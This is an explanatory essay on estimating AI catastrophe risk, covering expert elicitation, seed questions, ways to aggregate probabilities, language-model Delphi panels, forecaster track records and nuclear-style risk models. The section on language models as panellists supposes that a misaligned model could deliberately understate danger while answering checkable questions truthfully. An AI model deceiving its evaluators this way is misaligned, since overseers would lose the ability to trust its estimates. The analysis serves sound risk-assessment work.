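Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, make a more basic objection, that stable differences in experts' skill are too hard to measure. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, complained that they had ignored a large public record of experts' performance. He and his colleagues later tested the objection by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel. If experts' scores differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. A panel's average calibration score should then beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences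 in about a fifth of the panels.

This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others, but ten or fifteen questions may not be enough to tell which. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the weights depended heavily on which 13 questions the analysts used to set them. Eight experts got some weight on at least one set of questions, and seven of those got no weight on some sets and all of it on others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method rather than any particular set of weights.

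Cooke co-wrote the analyses of 33 and 49 studies, but the data are public. According to Colson and Cooke, Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues analysed 62 studies and also found a significant advantage for performance weights. All these studies had used Cooke's method, so the intelligence tournament is a more independent test. Hanea and colleagues put each year's best forecasters into a "super-group" for the following year, and it beat the other groups every time. Applying Cooke's weights within the super-group improved its score slightly in the one year they could try it. In the year they report in detail, neither the super-group's lead nor the gain from weighting was statistically significant.

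Getting experts to state their uncertainty may matter more than weighting them by performance. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of their medians up to 533, but the average of their full distributions had a median close to 200. Across 570 questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the distributions, even though performance weights had the advantage of being tuned on the same questions.

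### Finding seed questions about AI

Several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for NUREG-1150 (1990), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of severe accidents at five power plants, according to Lorenz and Fritz. The analysts trained the experts in probability and had them hear each other's evidence, then averaged their distributions with equal weights. They didn't test the experts with seed questions, and severe accidents are so rare that nobody could check the main results either.

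However, estimates about parts of such an accident can be checked. Researchers can study how radioactive material spreads through the air by releasing a harmless gas and measuring where it goes. The regulator later worked with the European Union on a study of this spread, and this time the experts answered 23 seed questions.

A panel on AI sabotage could do something similar. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the real question and by whether the answer exists yet. The best are predictions about the same subject, and the last resort is existing data about a neighbouring one. For the company with the code-writing agent, the options might be:

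| | Answer known soon | Answer already known to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent and company | Unauthorised actions that reviewers will confirm in the next 10,000 sessions | The same count from an unpublished audit of last quarter |
| Similar agent or setting | How often the next version tampers with code in a mock company | An unpublished test result for an older agent |

Uplift studies offer another way to check estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the studies' results with a risk model's estimates before adding those results to the model. Experts could also predict the results before they are published.

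Biologists have faced the same problem with new hazards. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had recently appeared in a species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the original species. Asking about older AI agents is a similar compromise. Hanea and Nane warn that nobody knows how well experts can extend their knowledge to related subjects.

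Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. In a couple of studies, experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. A panellist could therefore predict the miss rates of the human reviewer and the automated monitor accurately but have little idea whether the two would miss the same attempts.

Cooke's method is also designed for estimating quantities. Hanea and Nane say that analysts have rarely used it for probabilities of events, which need a different calibration score and many more seed questions. The sabotage panel could avoid this problem by estimating how many of 1,000 similar companies would have an incident.

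This doesn't work for human extinction, and no seed question closely resembles it. Questions about next quarter's incidents could show whose ranges are too narrow. They might also reward people who assume the future will resemble the recent past, the assumption that divided the skeptics from the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Good scores on such questions would be weak evidence of who is right about superintelligence.

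### Combining 0.1% and 25%

Without a test to provide weights, an analyst still has to choose how to combine that study's initial medians of 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group. The arithmetic mean is 12.6%. The other common choice is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.001 and 0.333, and the square root of their product is about 0.018, which is a probability of 1.8%. A government that would pay for a precaution only if the risk were above 5% would therefore pay for it if it used the arithmetic mean, but not if it used the geometric mean of the odds.

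Analysts convert probabilities to odds before taking the geometric mean because the geometric mean of probabilities is inconsistent. Colson and Cooke note that the geometric mean of 1% and 99% is about 10%. The same method also gives about a 10% chance of the event not happening, though the two chances should add up to 100%. Using odds gives 50% for both.

The arithmetic mean is easiest to defend if one of the groups is right and the analyst has no idea which, because it is then the fair betting price. It also keeps totals consistent. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misuse and 1% from loss of control, while another gives 1% and 10%. If both treat the two as mutually exclusive, both put the total at 11%. Arithmetic means give 5.5% for each cause, which add up to the same 11%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.24% for each cause, or only 6.48% in total.

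The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if both groups are judging the same evidence and each is off by some random factor. If one group is ten times too high and the other ten times too low, their errors would roughly cancel out. The geometric mean also handles new evidence better, because the order of updating and combining doesn't change the result. Suppose everyone agrees that a test result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The geometric mean gives 15% whether the groups update before or after their odds are combined. The arithmetic mean gives 39% if they update first and 59% if their estimates are combined first.

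The rules are also sensitive to different mistakes. If the skeptics had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1.8% to 0.18%. This sensitivity is a serious weakness when people's answers can change many thousandfold depending on whether they give percentages or "1 in X". The arithmetic mean is instead sensitive to errors in the higher figure, which determines almost all of its value.

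Forecasting tournaments can settle how to combine forecasts by trial and error. The team that won the intelligence tournament did well by pushing its combined forecasts further from 50%, on the theory that each forecaster had only part of the evidence. For AI catastrophes, there are no outcomes with which to tune such a rule. If either group might be right, the arithmetic mean seems the better basis for a decision, but an analyst should publish the two original figures with it, because nobody in the study believed the mean of 12.6%.

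Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is a separate mistake. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities. In 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, answers made by averaging quantiles failed the calibration test at the 5% level.

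### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz tried to make elicitation much cheaper by replacing the experts with language models in a version of Delphi first released in February 2026. Five copies of one model each get a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They read the same evidence and give estimates with reasons. Another copy summarises the answers anonymously, and the panel then revises its estimates. Repeating a human study of ransomware risk this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost $11.

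The quantities Lorenz and Fritz wanted to estimate have no known values, so they first tested the panels on questions with known answers. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI agent's success rate and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98 for panels of GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Their average error was 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average.

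The panels used the evidence they received. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the benchmarks became negative. Memory doesn't seem to explain the results, since the models' errors were about three to four times larger when they had to recall one benchmark's scores without any context. On a benchmark with separate scores for finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws, the overall correlation was 0.95 to 0.97, but this was partly because fixing flaws was much easier than finding them. Within each type of task, the correlation averaged only about 0.7.

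Predicting one benchmark score from many similar ones is also much easier than estimating the risk of a new system. On the largest benchmark, the panels were furthest off when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had seen, which is the usual situation when a company releases its strongest model yet. The panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. Anyone who read them as 90% ranges would be badly misled, though Lorenz and Fritz didn't ask for 90% ranges and warn against that reading.

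They then compared the AI panels with the human experts in three earlier studies. In a study of how AI help affects the chance of writing working malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points. But a second human panel's estimates differed from the first's by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's must have been at least 11.6 points from the second's. For a study of melting ice sheets, both models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts' figure. In the ransomware study, which supplied numbers for a cyber risk model, the AI panels' estimates mostly matched the humans' for probabilities but not for counts. For the most capable AI, Claude's estimate of the number of active attackers was 175, compared with 27 from GPT-5.1 and 30 from the humans.

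The ransomware study also reproduced a familiar problem with Delphi, in which anonymous feedback leads a panellist to move toward the majority's mistake. The question sheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims pay. The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay, as intended, but four of the five panellists on each model panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The one Claude panellist who read the question as the humans did started at $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing the summary and wrote, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000.

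Five personas on one model are a poor substitute for five experts. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel saw a summary of its answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only fell to 4.4. An analyst who saw only the final answers from one model could easily mistake the personas' agreement for certainty. Running several models and reporting the first-round answers would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

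In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reviewed other work on the method. In one study, models gave consistent and plausible estimates of cyber risks, but nobody could show that the estimates were accurate. Another found that models disagree with each other and favour situations common in their training data. Both problems are likely to be worse for failures that have never happened.

Another worry is circularity, since AI systems would be estimating the risk of AI systems. If developers have missed a weakness in their models, the models may miss it too, and a panel asked about extinction may just repeat estimates published online. A model with aims its developers didn't intend might also deliberately understate the danger. Seed questions wouldn't catch this, because the model could answer every checkable question truthfully and lie only about the rest. Using models from several companies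 helps if they have different faults, but they may share faults because they learn from much of the same text.

The mix-up over ransoms suggests using language models to find ambiguous questions, which avoids most of these problems. Before a human panel meets, an analyst could give the questions to several models, read their reasoning to find questions that can be understood in two ways, fix the wording and discard the models' estimates.

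## Can forecasters earn trust on rare AI failures through their record?

A panel can test its members with seed questions in an afternoon. Testing forecasters on their published predictions takes years, but we can now check some of the predictions about AI published a few years ago and see who foresaw the growth of AI's abilities. It's much harder to check who judges rare disasters well, because the disasters haven't happened.

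### How forecasts about AI turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had thought the main AI outcomes unlikely:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
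| AI's score on MMLU, which covers many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, multiplying each column would show that the outcomes favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The questions aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general speed of AI progress would have got all four wrong. If the outcomes count as a single observation, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

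Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that never predicts unusual events does well until one happens, so we can learn little from this result about how to forecast disasters.

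The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had seen similar errors in forecasting contests between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress the most. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

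The pattern continued over the 18 months of forecasts that Todd (2026) compared with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

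Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many of the other misses may have had the same cause, so the list is weaker evidence about anyone's general skill than its length suggests.

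Some forecasters were close or expected too much progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its measurable predictions had come true at about 65% of the expected pace, and they later revised the figure to 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, about the year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (a forecast of 62% against a result of 82%) and too high on a programming one (88% against 80.9%). Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

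### Does skill at predicting capabilities carry over to harm?

The tournament's organisers sorted participants by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate people were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This result doesn't support trusting worried people's estimates of extinction on the assumption that they understand AI better.

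This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently good forecasters from lucky ones, but the tournament had 38, and only some were about AI. If luck caused most of the differences in accuracy, the correlation would be near zero even if the most skilled forecasters agreed about extinction. The next set of questions will resolve in 2030.

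*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats near-term calibration as a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. This works only if skill on near-term questions transfers to longer-range ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns that superforecasters' skill in one domain may not carry over to another.

The survey that Epoch AI analysed offers a small test, because the same people forecast both benchmarks and risks. They estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas during 2025. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three levels. These medians have an average Brier penalty of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most forecasters had not expected models to give non-experts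 meaningful help in biology.

Three questions are too few to show that the group was bad at forecasting risk. The questions also didn't measure harm, since OpenAI raises a level when it judges that a model could help someone do damage, whether or not anyone does. To predict the damage, a forecaster also has to know who wants to cause it, what stops them and how quickly defenders respond.

The same people also misjudged other effects of AI on the world. They expected leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Because they erred in both directions, we can't correct their forecasts of harm just by assuming that they always underestimate.

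Forecasting in other fields shows that a good average record can hide errors where they matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which the probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Can anyone detect an overestimate of a rare event?

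Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks for a lifetime without it showing in their record.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a different set of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

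F and G differ only on events with a true probability below G's floor, which we can call ε. For such an event, with true probability p, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic rule is

p ln(p / ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − ε))

If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to ε, this averages about ε/4, or 0.0025. Only a fraction ε of all events have probabilities below the floor, so the advantage averaged over all events is ε²/4, or 0.000025. Under the Brier rule it is ε³/3, which is even smaller.

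Luck can hide such a small advantage. One forecaster's events might include more near-certainties, which are easy to score well on, or more of their unlikely events might happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a score at about 0.1 per event. The random error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier rule. If ε is 0.01, that is a hundred million events and a trillion events, respectively. They left out constants that would raise these figures to about two billion and two trillion.

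However, almost all of this luck comes from giving F and G different events. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, so F and G would get identical scores on 99% of them, and the luck on those questions would cancel out.

The only luck left is on events below the floor. If such an event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G. If it happens, F loses ln(ε / p). The variance of this difference, averaged over all events, is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance of finishing ahead, F's expected lead after N events has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

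N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

N = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

So about 100,000 shared questions are enough, a thousand times fewer than a hundred million. If an organiser asks only about events with true probabilities below 1%, every question helps to separate the two, and the number falls to

N = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,080

The Brier rule requires about 81,000 and 810 events, so its apparent disadvantage disappears as well. The logarithmic rule's figures are too low because they assume a bell curve, which fits poorly when only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. Correcting for this raises them to about 140,000 and 1,400.

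| | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| Same events, any probability | About 100,000 | About 80,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | About 1,000 | About 800 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an ordinary record contains too few unlikely events for anyone to detect G. But they go too far in calling the problem undetectable, because an organiser could find people like G by asking mostly about unlikely events. An AI system can readily answer a thousand questions, though that is a lot for a person, and Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

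Unlike F, real forecasters don't know the true probabilities, so their records are harder to tell apart. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI systems on the same Metaculus questions. The professionals finished slightly ahead, but two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 94% of the time.

### How many quiet years count as evidence

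A simpler way to catch an overestimate is to count how many of the forecast events happen. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were right every time, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result is reasonable evidence that 1% was too high. Equally strong evidence against a forecast of 0.01% would require about 30,000 events, none of which happened.

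Underestimates aren't much easier to catch by counting outcomes. If a forecaster says 0.01% when the true probability is 1%, we also need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, which would be good evidence against the forecaster's estimates.

These numbers are attainable for a common type of failure. A company whose agent handles 30,000 customer accounts could find out within a year whether a forecast of a 0.01% chance of a data leak per account was too high. The tournament took almost three years to resolve 38 questions. At that rate it would need more than 20 years to resolve 300, and most of those wouldn't be about rare AI failures.

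The events also have to be independent. Three hundred customers using the same model are all exposed to its flaws, so their results may amount to a single test. Three hundred separately developed models would be a much better test, although they may still have flaws in common if their developers copied each other's methods.

The events in a forecaster's record also have to be comparable to the failures being forecast. Someone who is right about 300 unlikely coups and bankruptcies has shown that they use "1%" sensibly for those kinds of events. Adding 300 weeks without a disaster at AI companies would help only if the weeks before a disaster look much like any others. If the danger comes from a more capable system that nobody has built, no number of weeks without a disaster from today's systems can show that the forecaster overestimated it.

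### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Since most people can't wait for thousands of outcomes, some researchers have looked for a way to reward forecasters without using outcomes at all. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting people with good records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

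They illustrate the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If they win a prize only when all three agree, any of the three answers could win. But suppose Anna always does the work, the others know that one of the three does, and they all expect serious work to lead to the same answer. Then everyone does best by doing the work and answering 500 million.

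The method therefore needs forecasters to believe that others are working hard and that hard work leads towards a common answer. There must also be no easier way to guess what the others will say. These conditions are doubtful for questions about extinction. Someone who believes the risk is 25% but expects the other team to say 1% can earn more by answering 1%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, people care about both the truth and the prize, so they report a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. With equal weights, this person would report 13%.

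To test scoring as an incentive, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to be scored against the outcomes, against a panel of superforecasters, or not at all. Each person answered ten questions about things like oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases by the end of the month. Both scored groups were more accurate than the unscored group. The two scored groups' best estimates were about equally accurate, but the group scored against the panel did slightly worse across their full ranges of estimates.

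This was an easier test than the method faces in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the set-up was closer to scoring people against a reliable stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the real outcomes. On extinction, both teams would be guessing each other's forecasts, and nobody would be rewarded for being right.

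In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, they underestimated the number of deaths. In August 2020, their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for the year, and the real figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes given forecasts that differed from what they believed, though usually not by much.

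The 2022 tournament also used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions. Its experts and superforecasters still gave final probabilities of extinction from AI that differed about eightfold, and the scoring didn't show which group was closer to the truth. The method may get people to take a question seriously, but it can't detect a mistake that both teams share.

### Early indicators

Another option is to score forecasts of smaller events that should happen before a disaster if the risk is real. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the panel's median forecast was $31 billion if AI progress is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow.

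The FBI's figure for 2026 will be available fairly soon. But the institute defined rapid and slow progress by what AI can do in 2030, so nobody can say until then which of the two forecasts to score. Even an annual figure of $31 billion might just mean that more victims reported their losses.

An early indicator is useful only if people agree beforehand on what it would mean. It also has to be related to the disaster and stay related once companies know that people are watching it. The median expert puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. An indicator that settled whether progress is rapid or slow would show which estimate applies, but it wouldn't test either one.

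Wording can also make an indicator less useful. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. A forecaster who had expected governments to step in early got no credit, despite arguably having understood the situation better than most. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, the question about AI's power to persuade people never got an answer, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework during the year.

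### Conditional questions that resolve soon

An organiser can also test forecasters on one link between a cause and a harm. The organiser might ask, "If this company lets its agent change code without human review next quarter, will auditors confirm an act of sabotage within three months?" If the company does so, the organiser scores everyone soon after, and otherwise voids the question.

A conditional question is void if its condition isn't met, so if the condition is met 10% of the time, the organiser has to ask 3,000 questions to get 300 scores. AI forecasters could answer that many cheaply, but Alexander lists conditional questions among the kinds on which their skill is still unproven. The answers are also relevant to a larger disaster only if it would start in a similar way.

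The answers are also easy to misread. Suppose forecasters give a 4% chance of sabotage if the company keeps human review and 2% if it drops review. They might still believe that review prevents sabotage, because the company would probably keep it only if the agent had already done something worrying. Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates, which governments are more likely to introduce when many people are dying. They suggest asking forecasters to assume that a policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. Forecasts made this way estimate the policy's effect, but they can't be scored in the usual way because no outcome can settle both versions of the question.

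For small failures, the company could avoid the problem by randomly choosing which of its projects get human review. Forecasters could predict the rate of unauthorised actions in the reviewed and unreviewed projects, and the results would show both whether they were right and how much review helped. After enough such trials, some forecasters would have a record of predicting what prevents AI failures.

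## Does splitting a scenario into steps give a better estimate?

A forecaster with no data on whole disasters may still know a lot about the steps that lead to them. Security engineers have never seen AI-aided hackers shut down a national power grid, but they know roughly how often phishing emails work and how often monitors miss an intruder. A risk model multiplies the probabilities of the steps to estimate the probability of the disaster. Nuclear engineers have used this method since the 1970s, so their early estimates can now be compared with real accidents.

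### A meltdown that had never happened

In 1957, the US government published an upper limit for the damage from a large reactor accident, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT. According to Nuclear News (2021), he proposed calculating the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and adding them up. The work took three years and cost about $4 million, and the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). US commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. That record alone could only rule out rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year.

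Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches on what happens next, such as whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the containment building holds. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes. If two independent pumps each fail 1% of the time and either can cool the reactor, cooling fails only when both pumps fail, which happens 0.01% of the time. If the reactor needs both pumps, cooling fails 1.99% of the time.

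Where the team had no data, engineers estimated probabilities for individual steps, but nobody directly estimated the probability of a core melt as a whole. The team calculated that probability to be about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, the average American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. The team thought its accident probabilities might be five times too high or too low.

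### What the reviewers found

The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to check the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team's stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small, though they had no better number.

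The reviewers' harshest criticism was of how the team handled failures with a common cause. In one type of reactor, a single control rod fails to insert about once in 10,000 attempts. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods all fail. This is one in a trillion if rods fail independently, and one in a million if one failure in a hundred takes the other rods with it. The team took the geometric mean of these, one in a billion. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. A plain average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher.

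The reviewers also doubted that the team had found every important route to a melt. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. At the worst point, the only pump still adding water to the reactor was one not designed for the job. Yet the study didn't treat fire as an important cause of accidents, and the reviewers doubted that fires or earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed. On the other hand, the Browns Ferry staff improvised and shut the reactor down safely. The study didn't account for such improvisation, which would make its figure too high.

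The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was less critical. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that if the figures were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four, and that they were probably too pessimistic. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites EPRI's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

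Six months after the review, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation, and about half the core melted. Lewis and colleagues cite a count of 659 reactor-years of experience in the US and abroad. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt over that period was about 3%. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it was 15%. The accident was therefore surprising, but it was weak evidence against the study.

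In 2011, a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima in Japan and three more cores melted. By then, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about 0.7 meltdowns. (This leaves out Chernobyl, whose design the study didn't cover, and assumes that a rate for American reactors applies elsewhere.) If the four meltdowns were independent, the chance of seeing that many would be under 1%. But the tsunami caused three of them, and if those three count as one accident, the chance of at least two accidents is about 16%, which is compatible with the study. How well the estimate fits the record therefore depends on how one treats common causes, which was the part of the study the reviewers trusted least.

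The study's ranking of dangers has proved more accurate than its estimate of the total risk. It identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as major contributors, and the reviewers complained that the NRC was paying these causes too little attention. All three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC now uses this kind of analysis throughout its work, alongside engineering judgement.

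### From test scores to dollars

SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, wants AI companies and regulators to follow the nuclear example. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps, which they developed on cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives about 560 possibilities. With the help of cybersecurity experts, SaferAI cut these to nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.
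2. Split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is itself a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving around inside it.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who don't use AI, from incident reports and other records. An expert reviews the figures. As a check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.
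4. Pick indicators of what an AI system can do. SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried this with Cybench on a single step.
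6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

Such a model multiplies its factors together, so the total can more than double even when no single factor does. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $25 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 20%, and the damage per success by 10%, and raises the success rate from 5% to 8%, the expected damage rises to about $63 million.

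For the last step, an analyst turns each expert's best guess and range into a curve. Probabilities get a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a related curve called PERT, whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies them to get one possible figure for the damage. Repeating this many times (Monte Carlo simulation) produces the distribution. All the values in each run come from one expert so that a pessimist's estimates don't cancel out against an optimist's.

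### The nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that in seven of the nine models, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 do more expected damage than attackers without AI. The increase is largest for amateur phishing, because AI can research targets and write personalized emails. Expected damage rises again for a hypothetical AI that reliably solves every task on both benchmarks, and the distributions generally get wider. No single factor explains the increase across all nine models.

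Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. SaferAI invited 43 experts and nine accepted. Following the IDEA protocol, each expert made up to 50 estimates and then revised them. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight models, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas, much as Lorenz and Fritz did, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

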